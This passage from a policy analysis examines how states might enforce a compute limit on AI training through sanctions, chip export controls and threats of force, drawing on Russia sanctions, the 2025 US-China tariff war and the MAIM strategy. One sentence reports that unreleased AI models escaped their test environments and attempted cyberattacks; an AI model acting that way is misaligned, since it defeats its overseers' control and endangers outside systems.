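Only one of the 40 successes that Pape rechecked had a target comparable to the United States or China today. In 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands to make them change their policies towards Israel. The embargo cost the two countries an estimated 0.4 per cent of their output. Hufbauer and colleagues had counted it as a success, but Pape points out that neither government conceded and the producers gave up.

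In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter stopped most American grain sales to it. The Soviets bought grain from Argentina and other suppliers instead, and American farmers complained so much that President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

Great powers are often the targets of sanctions. Morgan and colleagues found that the United States was the most frequent target, with 103 cases, and that China was the target in about 45. But Japan, South Korea and the European Union also rank near the top, which suggests that many of these cases were trade disputes. Governments have seldom used sanctions to make a great power give up something it considered vital to its security.

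### Russia since 2022

The largest recent attempt to sanction a great power followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. American and European leaders threatened severe sanctions before February 2022, but Putin invaded anyway, and the sanctions that followed also failed. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total, and cut several large banks off from SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks. From December 2022, the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies barred their shippers and insurers from handling Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. The European Union lowered its cap to $47.60 in September 2025 and to $44.10 in February 2026.

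Russia's economy held up better than forecasters expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund predicted that it would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year, but it shrank by less than 2 per cent. It then grew by about 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, largely because of military spending, and by about 1 per cent in 2025.

Russia shifted trade to countries that had not joined the sanctions. Its trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024, and India, which had bought very little Russian crude before the war, came to get about a third of its crude imports from Russia. *Trump and Xi Turn Back the Clock*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, calls China the top buyer of Russian oil and a provider of "critical support" to the war. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions episodes lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power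 helped the target, and under six when none did.

The sanctions reduced Russia's resources. Russia sold its oil at a discount, paid middlemen for Western electronics and could not spend its frozen reserves, so it presumably had fewer weapons than it otherwise would have. But it was still fighting in late 2025. In Pape's terms, the measures had some success as economic warfare but little as sanctions.

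Making a state poorer would do even less to stop a training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $3 billion, and Russia spent well over $100 billion a year on its armed forces while under sanctions. A government that wanted the cluster would cut other spending first.

Governments that impose sanctions can also be cautious about using the assets they freeze. In December 2025, European Union governments could not agree on a plan to lend Russia's frozen reserves to Ukraine, partly because Belgium, where most of the reserves are held, feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation. They borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead.

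### The tariff war of 2025

The closest test of sanctions between the United States and China, the two states that matter most for a compute limit, is their 2025 tariff dispute, which began over trade and drugs. Trump put a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025, citing China's role in the fentanyl trade, and doubled it in March. On 2 April he announced another 34 per cent. China matched that two days later, and the two governments raised their rates in turn for a week, according to the World Economic Forum's *US-China Trade Policy Timeline 2025*. By 11 April the American rate was 145 per cent, including the fentanyl tariff, and China's was 125 per cent. Trade between the two largest economies would have nearly stopped if those rates had lasted.

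*China's sanctions gambit* (Bohman, Wong and Ferguson, 2025) describes how Beijing also put American companies on sanctions lists, stopped some farm imports on food safety grounds and told airlines not to accept Boeing aircraft. The most effective measure was a licence requirement for exports of seven rare earth elements, announced on 4 April. Manufacturers use rare earths to make small, powerful magnets for cars, industrial robots, fighter jets and guided missiles, and China dominates the supply. By requiring licences instead of banning exports, Beijing could adjust the pressure through its approvals and blame delays on paperwork.

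On 12 May, in Geneva, both governments cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days, but China kept its rare earth licences. As Baldwin (2026) explains in *When Trump Met Escalation Dominance*, the agreement covered only Chinese retaliation against the United States, and Beijing had presented the licences as a national security rule that applied to every country. In May Ford shut its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week because it had no magnets. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up approvals for American firms but kept the licensing system, according to *London Calling*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Beijing also reportedly limited the licences to six months.

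Both governments escalated again in the autumn. Washington's Affiliates Rule extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China widened its rare earth controls far beyond the April list and applied them to some goods made abroad. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff from November. On 30 October, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce.

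| Measure | What the Busan truce did |
|---|---|
| American fentanyl tariff | Halved from 20% to 10%, taking the overall rate from about 57% to 47% |
| American threat of a 100% tariff | Dropped |
| American Affiliates Rule | Suspended for a year |
| China's October rare earth controls | Suspended for a year |
| China's earlier rare earth licensing | Remained in force |
| Port fees on each other's ships | Suspended |

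China also promised to resume buying American soybeans and to act against exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's main China tariffs did not authorise them. A 15 per cent global tariff replaced them, and the average American tariff on Chinese goods fell from 36.8 to 29.7 per cent, according to figures quoted by China Briefing. The trade truce between the two countries still held, though neither side was fully satisfied, and at the Washington summit in September they extended it by two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials complained China was behind on its rare earth deliveries and on a pledge to buy $17 billion of farm goods other than soybeans.

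The United States and China put the two-month extension of their trade truce into effect on 9 November. China kept its 24 per cent tariff on American goods suspended, kept a 10 per cent tariff in place, and extended its waivers on critical minerals to 10 January 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). China's tariff commission said it was watching for new American tariffs under a different law and would adjust its countermeasures if they came. A package of tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods remained unfinished.

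### Why both sides backed down

Washington's tariffs hurt American firms that relied on Chinese parts. In early May, arrivals at the Port of Los Angeles dropped sharply, and retailers warned of empty shelves. Baldwin, a trade economist, concludes that China had "escalation dominance", meaning it could escalate the conflict to a level where the United States would do worse. Bohman and colleagues think China's retaliation "almost certainly" influenced the American decision, but they give much of the credit to financial markets and to domestic groups hurt by the tariffs Trump had imposed on the rest of the world at the same time. The White House had warned in April that it would punish any country that retaliated, but by May China had much the same terms as countries that hadn't retaliated.

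Beijing was also under pressure, because its growth depended on exports and demand at home was weak. American imports of Chinese goods fell by about 30 per cent in 2025, to $308 billion, according to *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing yields modest results* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Chinese exporters found other customers and sent some goods to the United States through third countries, but that took time. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described both leaders as negotiating from weakness in 2026, political for Trump and economic for Xi.

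The episode offers only limited support for the sceptic's claim that governments might not punish a great power because they would hurt themselves. Both governments quickly imposed tariffs that would once have seemed unthinkable, but they could not sustain them, and the highest rates lasted about a month. The cost to the punisher also depended greatly on the tool. The American tariff on nearly everything China sold was expensive for Americans, but China lost almost nothing by withholding magnets, which earn it very little.

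The evidence much more strongly supports the claim that a great power can retaliate against its punishers. China answered each American escalation with one of its own, and its rare earth controls helped to undo an American export restriction within weeks. In *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset*, a Reuters report in The Star, Joe Mazur of the consultancy Trivium China called the year a vindication of "never striking first but always striking back". Washington obtained some purchases and promises, but the Busan talks did not cover the issues Trump had raised in April, including China's industrial policy and its excess manufacturing capacity.

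The 2025 record may not carry over to a compute dispute. Pape would call the 2025 conflict largely a trade war, in which a government that backs down gives up only money. China would presumably resist harder over a training run, and the United States would accept more economic harm to stop one. That record doesn't show which of these effects would be larger.

Chinese leverage may also fade with use. After China restricted rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan spent a decade finding other suppliers and became much less dependent on China. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025), China's hold on supply chains will still outlast the American one, because industrial processing is harder to rebuild than high technology is to imitate. An industry executive quoted by Baldwin expected a robust supply chain without China to take 10 to 15 years to build, which is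 long enough to cover most plans for a compute limit.

### Who could sanction the United States

If the United States broke a compute limit, China would be the only country with both the means and a strong motive to punish it. China's best tool is its control of rare earth exports, and its lists of unreliable entities would let it single out the company that ran the training. It had already opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia in December 2024. The main weakness of rare earth controls is that they are hard to limit to one country. The April licensing system also delayed deliveries to Europe, where some carmakers and medical equipment firms stopped production. Bohman and colleagues suspect that this was partly a deliberate warning to Brussels. If similar delays occurred in a compute dispute, China could lose the support of governments that agreed with it about the violation.

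The European Union's economy is large enough to hurt the United States, and in 2023 the EU adopted a law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, that allows it to restrict trade, investment and public contracts in response to economic pressure, but it has been reluctant to go that far. In July 2025 it prepared retaliatory tariffs on about €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them and accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports. European governments depended on American weapons and intelligence, especially for Ukraine, and they would probably consider the same dependence when deciding how to respond to a compute violation. Financial sanctions would be weaker still, because the world's banks need dollars more than American banks need any other currency.

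No country or coalition could sanction the United States as the United States and its allies sanctioned Russia. China could do serious economic harm, but it would have to act alone, and the United States could retaliate with its own sanctions. The United States might also count on allies to help ship goods around the Chinese controls, much as China helped Russia.

### Sanctions against the clock

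In the study by Hufbauer and colleagues, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones lasted 8.4. Morgan and colleagues found a mean of 2.43 years across cases that include quick threats and exclude ongoing disputes. The table compares these durations, and two from 2025, with the time a 10^27 FLOP training run takes, using the same assumptions as the earlier breakout calculations.

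| Period | Length | Runs completed with 100,000 H100s | Runs completed with 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tariffs to the Geneva truce, 2025 | 31 days | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| China's first rare earth licensing to the Busan truce | 209 days | 0.7 | 7 |
| Average case in Morgan and colleagues' dataset | 2.43 years | 3 | 31 |
| Average successful case in Hufbauer and colleagues' study | 4.4 years | 6 | 56 |

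The tariff war went from its peak to the Geneva truce in a month, which is about as fast as economic pressure has ever moved a great power. That would be soon enough to interrupt a training run on 100,000 chips, but slightly too late for one on a million. The case was also unusual, because the tariffs affected nearly all trade at once and each government could relieve the other by signing an agreement that restored the terms of a few weeks earlier. Sanctions on a violator would start only after other states had agreed on the evidence.

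Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose the heaviest sanctions at once, because a gradual approach gives the target time to find other suppliers and rally its public. The successful sanctions they studied cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its output, twice as much as the failed ones. The United States would struggle to impose a loss that large on China by itself. Before the trade war, the United States bought about $440 billion of Chinese goods a year, a little over 2 per cent of China's output, and a complete embargo would cost China less than that once exporters found other buyers. A larger penalty would need Europe and Japan to join, and a fast training run wouldn't leave enough time to assemble a coalition.

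Sanctions imposed after the run could still serve as a punishment, and the prospect of them could still deter. They would add to C in the deterrence condition but would not stop the project, so the penalty alone would have to outweigh the gain. Its size depends on how long the sanctions last. Losing 3.3 per cent of output would cost China roughly $650 billion a year, or more than $3 trillion over five years. If the sanctions lasted only as long as the peak tariffs of 2025, the loss would be about $55 billion. Even that might deter a government seeking a modest commercial advantage, but one that expected AI to decide the balance of power would probably accept the larger loss.

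Chinese leaders have reason to expect the smaller one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Beijing learned from 2025 to answer punitive American measures by hitting back harder. American leaders saw how quickly their own factories ran short, so they have less reason than before to think that sanctions would be easy to sustain. Both would also have to decide when to lift sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues point out that a promise to lift them can persuade a target, as it did when Libya gave up its weapons of mass destruction programmes. But a state could not prove that it had deleted a forbidden model, so the countries imposing sanctions would have to accept less than they wanted or keep the sanctions indefinitely.

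As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, pressure has more time to work while a facility is still being built, and a threat of sanctions at that stage might persuade a cautious government to stop. It would have little effect on a determined government that could buy or make the chips it needed.

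## Cutting off the supply of AI chips

A supply cutoff denies a state the chips, chipmaking machines or materials it needs for computing power. A government under sanctions can pay for a training run by spending less on something else, but it still has to get the chips. A complete cutoff that came early enough would therefore make a violation impossible rather than just expensive. The United States has imposed a partial cutoff on China since October 2022, so there is a record to judge the approach by.

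### Who controls the chip supply chain

Nvidia designs its chips with specialised software, mainly from American firms. TSMC then makes them by projecting the circuit pattern onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML's machines can use. A factory can make nearly as fine a pattern with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

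A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package.

| Link | Main suppliers | Governments that could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
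| Design | Nvidia | United States |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Raw materials such as gallium and rare earths | Chinese producers | China |

The United States appears in most rows because it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology or software, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses both. Its chip controls began as a largely unilateral policy but now rely on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

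China could withhold materials from the United States, as it did with rare earths in 2025, but the governments that control the other links in the chip supply chain all depend on American protection. Taiwan is very unlikely to stop TSMC's shipments to punish Washington for a large training run. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States. A cutoff could therefore enforce a compute limit on China, but probably not on the United States.

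### What a cutoff leaves running

A cutoff stops new chips from arriving but leaves existing ones running, unless they can be disabled remotely. If a state owned one million AI chips and lost 10 per cent of those remaining each year, it would still have about 590,000 after five years (1,000,000 × 0.9^5).

Public figures on how quickly owners retire AI chips are scarce. The large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years for accounting purposes, but older chips often stay in use for longer. Owners mostly replace chips because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. A state that could not buy newer chips would have no reason to scrap its old ones and would lose only those that broke, some of which it could strip for parts. Its losses might therefore be below 10 per cent a year, though constant heavy use would raise them.

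China's stock of AI chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a stock of about two million. The table shows how much of that stock would remain after five years of a perfect cutoff, and how long a run of 10^27 FLOP would take using every remaining chip at 40 per cent of its peak performance.

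| Chips lost each year | Left of 1 million after five years | Left of 2 million after five years | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | About 14 days |
| 10% | 590,000 | 1,180,000 | About 25 days |
| 20% | 328,000 | 655,000 | About 44 days |
| 30% | 168,000 | 336,000 | About 86 days |

No government could realistically put all of its chips on one run, because they belong to competing companies and sit in many data centres. If China could gather only a tenth of its chips, the run would take about 145 days at the start of the cutoff and about 245 days after five years of losing 10 per cent of them a year. A determined government could wait that long. A cutoff that began when inspectors found an illegal run would do almost nothing to stop it.

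Cutting off chip supplies would constrain the United States even less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative worldwide sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and the total has grown since. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so the American share of that early count would be about 11 million. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If every supplier stopped selling to the United States, it could still in principle reach 10^27 FLOP in under three days with the chips it already has.

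A cutoff does much more damage to a state's position in a race. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the latest twelve months of sales account for about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. Two years into a cutoff, the rest of the world would have about six times as much computing power as when it began, while the excluded state's stock would have shrunk.

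In the deterrence condition, a chip cutoff adds a lot to the penalty C but very little to q, the chance that the response stops the project. It partly answers Iklé's complaint that restoring the balance leaves a cheater no worse off, because if China broke a limit and both countries went back to racing, China would have fewer new chips. But the penalty takes years to build up, and a government that expected one forbidden training run to decide the race would give it little weight.

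### Four years of American controls

The October 2022 rules restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and related technical support. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed just under the limits. The US government tightened the limits in 2023 and again in 2024, when it also restricted high-bandwidth memory.

The controls limited how much computing power China has. About 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China, counting the chips it makes itself. Huawei, the telecoms company that has become China's main AI chipmaker, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia on its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that this data centre has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

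The export controls did much less to hold back Chinese models. DeepSeek's r1, released in January 2025, matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, as Goldstein and Salib noted in an essay soon afterwards. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted by using chips that complied with the export rules, improving their software and building models that needed less computing. Training r1 took about four times the computing that the MIRI draft would allow. The controls left China with a tenth of the world's computing power, but they did not come close to keeping its developers under a strict compute limit.

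Many chips also got through. Epoch estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Even the smaller number, in one cluster, could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 100 days. Customs records suggest that some of the chips went through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Huawei separately obtained processors from TSMC through intermediaries, a route that RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calls TSMC's "secret pipeline".

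The United States then loosened its policy. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and other American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licence applications for chips up to the level of the H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would deny them. The H200 is an Nvidia chip with the H100's processing power and more memory.

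Washington will struggle to threaten China with the loss of chips that Beijing already discourages its companies from buying. China's internet regulator told companies in September 2025 not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. After Trump's announcement, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidy programmes, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). H200 shipments stalled in 2026, and Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

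### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies had meanwhile found a legal way around the controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China. In mid-November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text, which is unusual for an export rule.

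The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 H100s, counted across linked data centres. A cluster of that size would take about 38 days to reach the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and more than a century to reach 10^27.

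Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese firms have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but it exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States. It also narrows the ways to show that chips made by foreign factories for certain outside designers are not restricted data-centre chips.

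Washington's enforcement against its own companies has been less firm than its rules. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December by the China research firm Rhodium Group, describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Reports in November alleged that the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had held up a blacklisting for months. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other firms in the region on 23 November, after the reports appeared. Chinese officials would have reason to lower their estimate of r, the chance that Washington carries out a response that costs American firms money.

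The remote access rule may also have removed a useful source of leverage. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia can disconnect a Chinese customer within hours, whereas Washington cannot take back a chip that is already in Shenzhen. A government that depends on rented computing power is therefore exposed to a fast cutoff. But renting gives China more computing power until it is cut off, and Beijing would be unwise to let its most important projects depend on rented chips.

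### Do the controls use up their own leverage?

Critics say the controls push China to make its own chips, after which there will be nothing left to cut off. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste the chance to keep China dependent on American computing. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* says Huawei executives have openly acknowledged how much American policy helped them.

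Export controls seem to have helped Huawei win Chinese customers. Nvidia supplied about 90 per cent of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei could hardly have won so many customers so quickly if they had still been free to buy Nvidia's best products. China also bought roughly $50 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, about two-fifths of world sales, and much of that was probably stockpiling against further restrictions.

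But Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for years before the controls, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, and it kept favouring Huawei after Washington reopened sales. The controls were therefore probably not the only reason for its policy. They seem to have led Chinese companies to adopt a goal that their government already had.

China is also a long way from replacing foreign chips. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the main bottleneck, and without foreign memory the share could be around 1 per cent by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the share at 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even on very generous assumptions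 about the number of chips Huawei can make. That paper argues for keeping the controls, but Epoch, which does not, reaches similar figures.

Chinese factories also still depend on foreign machines. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes advanced processors on older ASML equipment that needs regular maintenance. Chiu's *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* (2026) reports that China's own immersion lithography machines, the most advanced type after extreme ultraviolet, are not ready for production, and that servicing by American and allied firms speeds their development. Stopping the servicing would hit Chinese chip production much sooner than a ban on new machines. It would work only if allies joined in, and Chen and Tozzi's *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2026) stresses that Washington has to rally them.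 Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns against assuming that other governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to American technology.

A country violating a compute limit needs only enough chips for one forbidden training run, whereas most of the debate over chip supply is about whether China can catch up with the United States. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million expected from the United States. A B300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so even the low estimate equals over 120,000 H100s. If Huawei could link them in one cluster, the cluster would perform 10^27 FLOP in about eight months.

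Chinese chips have high defect rates and are spread among many developers, which would slow a training run. But China may already make enough chips to break a strict compute limit without imports, many years before it could match Nvidia. A cutoff would therefore provide leverage for longer in the race for AI leadership than in enforcing a compute limit.

Huawei's output could grow even if the Chinese share were 1 per cent in 2028. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5 times a year, 1 per cent of it in 2028 would be more than Huawei made in 2026.

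### The threat to throttle

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, proposes using chips to obtain a compute agreement in the first place. It argues that Beijing will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's chip supply to get a mutual deal. The proposal came soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, following incidents in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib had also argued for international collaboration instead of a race in early 2025, after DeepSeek released r1, but without the threat.

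Such a threat would work by making China's alternative to a deal worse. A government that is behind but catching up has little reason to accept a freeze, but it has more reason if it expects to fall further behind. To show how much difference American policy could make, the table gives Rhodium Group's projections of how many times more computing power the United States will have installed in 2030 than Chinese firms can use, including what they rent.

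| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: China rents from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict: controls on renting, smuggling and H200s | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls are a serious threat if China's chip industry disappoints, because they more than triple the American lead. If the industry does well, they only raise the lead from threefold to fivefold. The strength of the threat therefore depends on how well Chinese leaders expect their own factories to do, and their lack of enthusiasm for the H200 suggests they are optimistic. American officials who believe Epoch's figures on memory would think Beijing is too optimistic, but Beijing will decide based on its own estimate.

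Beijing would also have to believe that Washington meant to go through with a cutoff, and the American record is mixed. The United States tightened controls for three years, relaxed them in January 2026 and tightened them again in November. It also suspended its Affiliates Rule in 2025, within weeks of China's rare earth restrictions. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between strict and loose controls, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

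It would be harder to convince Beijing that compliance would end the pressure, an assurance Schelling thought essential to compellence. American officials have mostly justified the controls as a way to keep advanced technology from China's military, and that reason would still apply after an agreement on AI training. Congress could also limit what a president can offer. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) outlines five bills to tighten the controls, including one that would extend export law to cloud computing. The White House also has not tried the exchange that Goldstein and Salib want. Carnegie observed that Trump appeared to get nothing from China for the H200 decision, and the November rule came with no public offer to withdraw it in return for a slowdown.

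Threats can also damage the trust that an agreement needs. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China, including the chip controls that make up a large part of it, has held back an international framework for safe AI. That is hard to test, since the same rivalry might have blocked a framework without any controls. Still, Chinese officials have some reason to see throttling the chip supply as another move in the rivalry, and to doubt that Washington would slow down once it had the advantage.

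Anthropic and many other supporters of strict controls go further than Goldstein and Salib. They argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too, and that tight controls are the way to slow China. In that case, throttling China's chip supply would replace its agreement instead of helping to win it, and Beijing would have nothing to gain by signing. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks the fear of China winning while America slows down rests on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. If Vagle is right, the United States could offer to slow down first with less risk, and would have less need to threaten China's chip supply.

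### After a deal is signed

If the threat succeeds and both countries accept a compute limit, Beijing would presumably want the controls relaxed in return. If Washington refused, China would have received nothing for signing and might see little reason to stay in the agreement. If Washington agreed, China would begin to build up a stock of chips that no later cutoff could remove, so a cutoff would become a weaker way to enforce the limit.

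The leverage would fade faster if China's purchases grew more slowly. If China bought 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, each year's deliveries would add about one and a half times everything it had bought until then, and the threat of a cutoff would stay serious. If it bought the same amount every year, the sixth year's delivery would add only 20 per cent to the total from the first five. A compute limit would probably slow the growth of demand, since companies could no longer train larger models, so the threat would weaken sooner.

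Washington could keep more of its leverage by renting computing power to China instead of selling it chips, because it could cut off access immediately if China broke the limits. But this would make China dependent in a way the United States is not, since American data centres could run for years without Chinese materials. A government unwilling to remain second would probably see this as permanent subordination and insist on owning some of its chips.

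The threat to throttle chip supplies is therefore better suited to starting an agreement than to enforcing one. It is strongest while China still wants many foreign chips and has not yet received them.

### Barnett's closing window

That period may be short. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett takes the MIRI draft as the model of what governments would be trying to do. The developments include the spread of chips to places nobody tracks, more efficient training, the creation of a dangerous model and a loss of political will.

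Barnett rates how hard each would be to undo. A lack of deterrence and enforcement is among the four that governments could reverse, because leaders can change their minds. Losing track of existing chips or of new chip production would be difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so a hidden copy would fit on a cheap portable drive. Governments might therefore become willing to enforce a limit after they had lost the practical means to do so.

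Algorithmic progress weakens a cutoff the most. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, if a state cut off from new chips lost 10 per cent of its stock each year but kept its researchers working, its remaining chips could achieve 2.7 times (0.9 × 3) as much each year as the year before. After five years, they could achieve about 140 times as much as the original stock could when the cutoff began. The MIRI draft would restrict the research behind this progress, but a violator would presumably ignore that rule too.

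Barnett also expects governments that foresee a ban to stockpile chips and hide them, perhaps in military data centres that they would not want inspectors to enter. A public threat to restrict supplies would give China the same reason to stockpile. A deal or a cutoff would have to follow quickly, because Chinese buyers and smugglers could build up reserves during the bargaining.

The paper recommends that governments track chips, require new ones to report their location, and steer small buyers towards cloud access so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres. It also favours export controls on chipmaking machines, to keep production in a few factories that inspectors could watch. These controls keep most production concentrated for now, but they also encourage China to become self-reliant by building a second supply chain, which foreign governments could not restrict or monitor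 without its consent. Selling China more machines would help it build that chain faster, so the controls still look like the better choice over the next few years.

Barnett is fairly optimistic about enforcement. He expects that leaders who feared AI enough to restrain their own developers would also fear it enough to act against a violator. That is likely to be true in the first year or two of an agreement. It is less certain after a decade without a disaster, when a cutoff would cost Nvidia and its suppliers a large market and the violator might already own enough chips to outlast it. A government that wanted to stop a training run in time would then have to act against the data centre itself.

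## Threats of force and sabotage

Sanctions and chip cutoffs act too slowly to stop a training run that takes weeks or months, but an attack on the data centre could stop it in a day. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in three countries to keep rivals from getting nuclear weapons. None of those countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both could. A threat of force could hold either of them to a compute limit only if its leaders believed the other would risk nuclear retaliation.

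### From an op-ed to a strategy

In TIME in March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to halt large training runs worldwide, and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). He thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the halt, because he expected a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. He meant force used by states against a violator as a last resort, though some readers took the article as a call for violence by individuals.

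Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, kept to this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want inspectors to monitor every cluster larger than a handful of advanced chips. If a government refused inspection, other governments should try diplomacy first but be ready to destroy the data centre as a last resort, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. The argument is consistent, but anyone who doubts that a data centre is more dangerous than a nuclear war will find the proposal reckless.

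Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a strategy that does not need a treaty, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM): rival states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project. It has four premises:

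1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence, or lost control of one, would threaten the survival of every other state.
2. Other states can see such a project coming.
3. They can disable it.
4. Since every state knows this, each holds back.

The responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest responses gives the other government a chance to stop and shows it how seriously its rival takes the matter.

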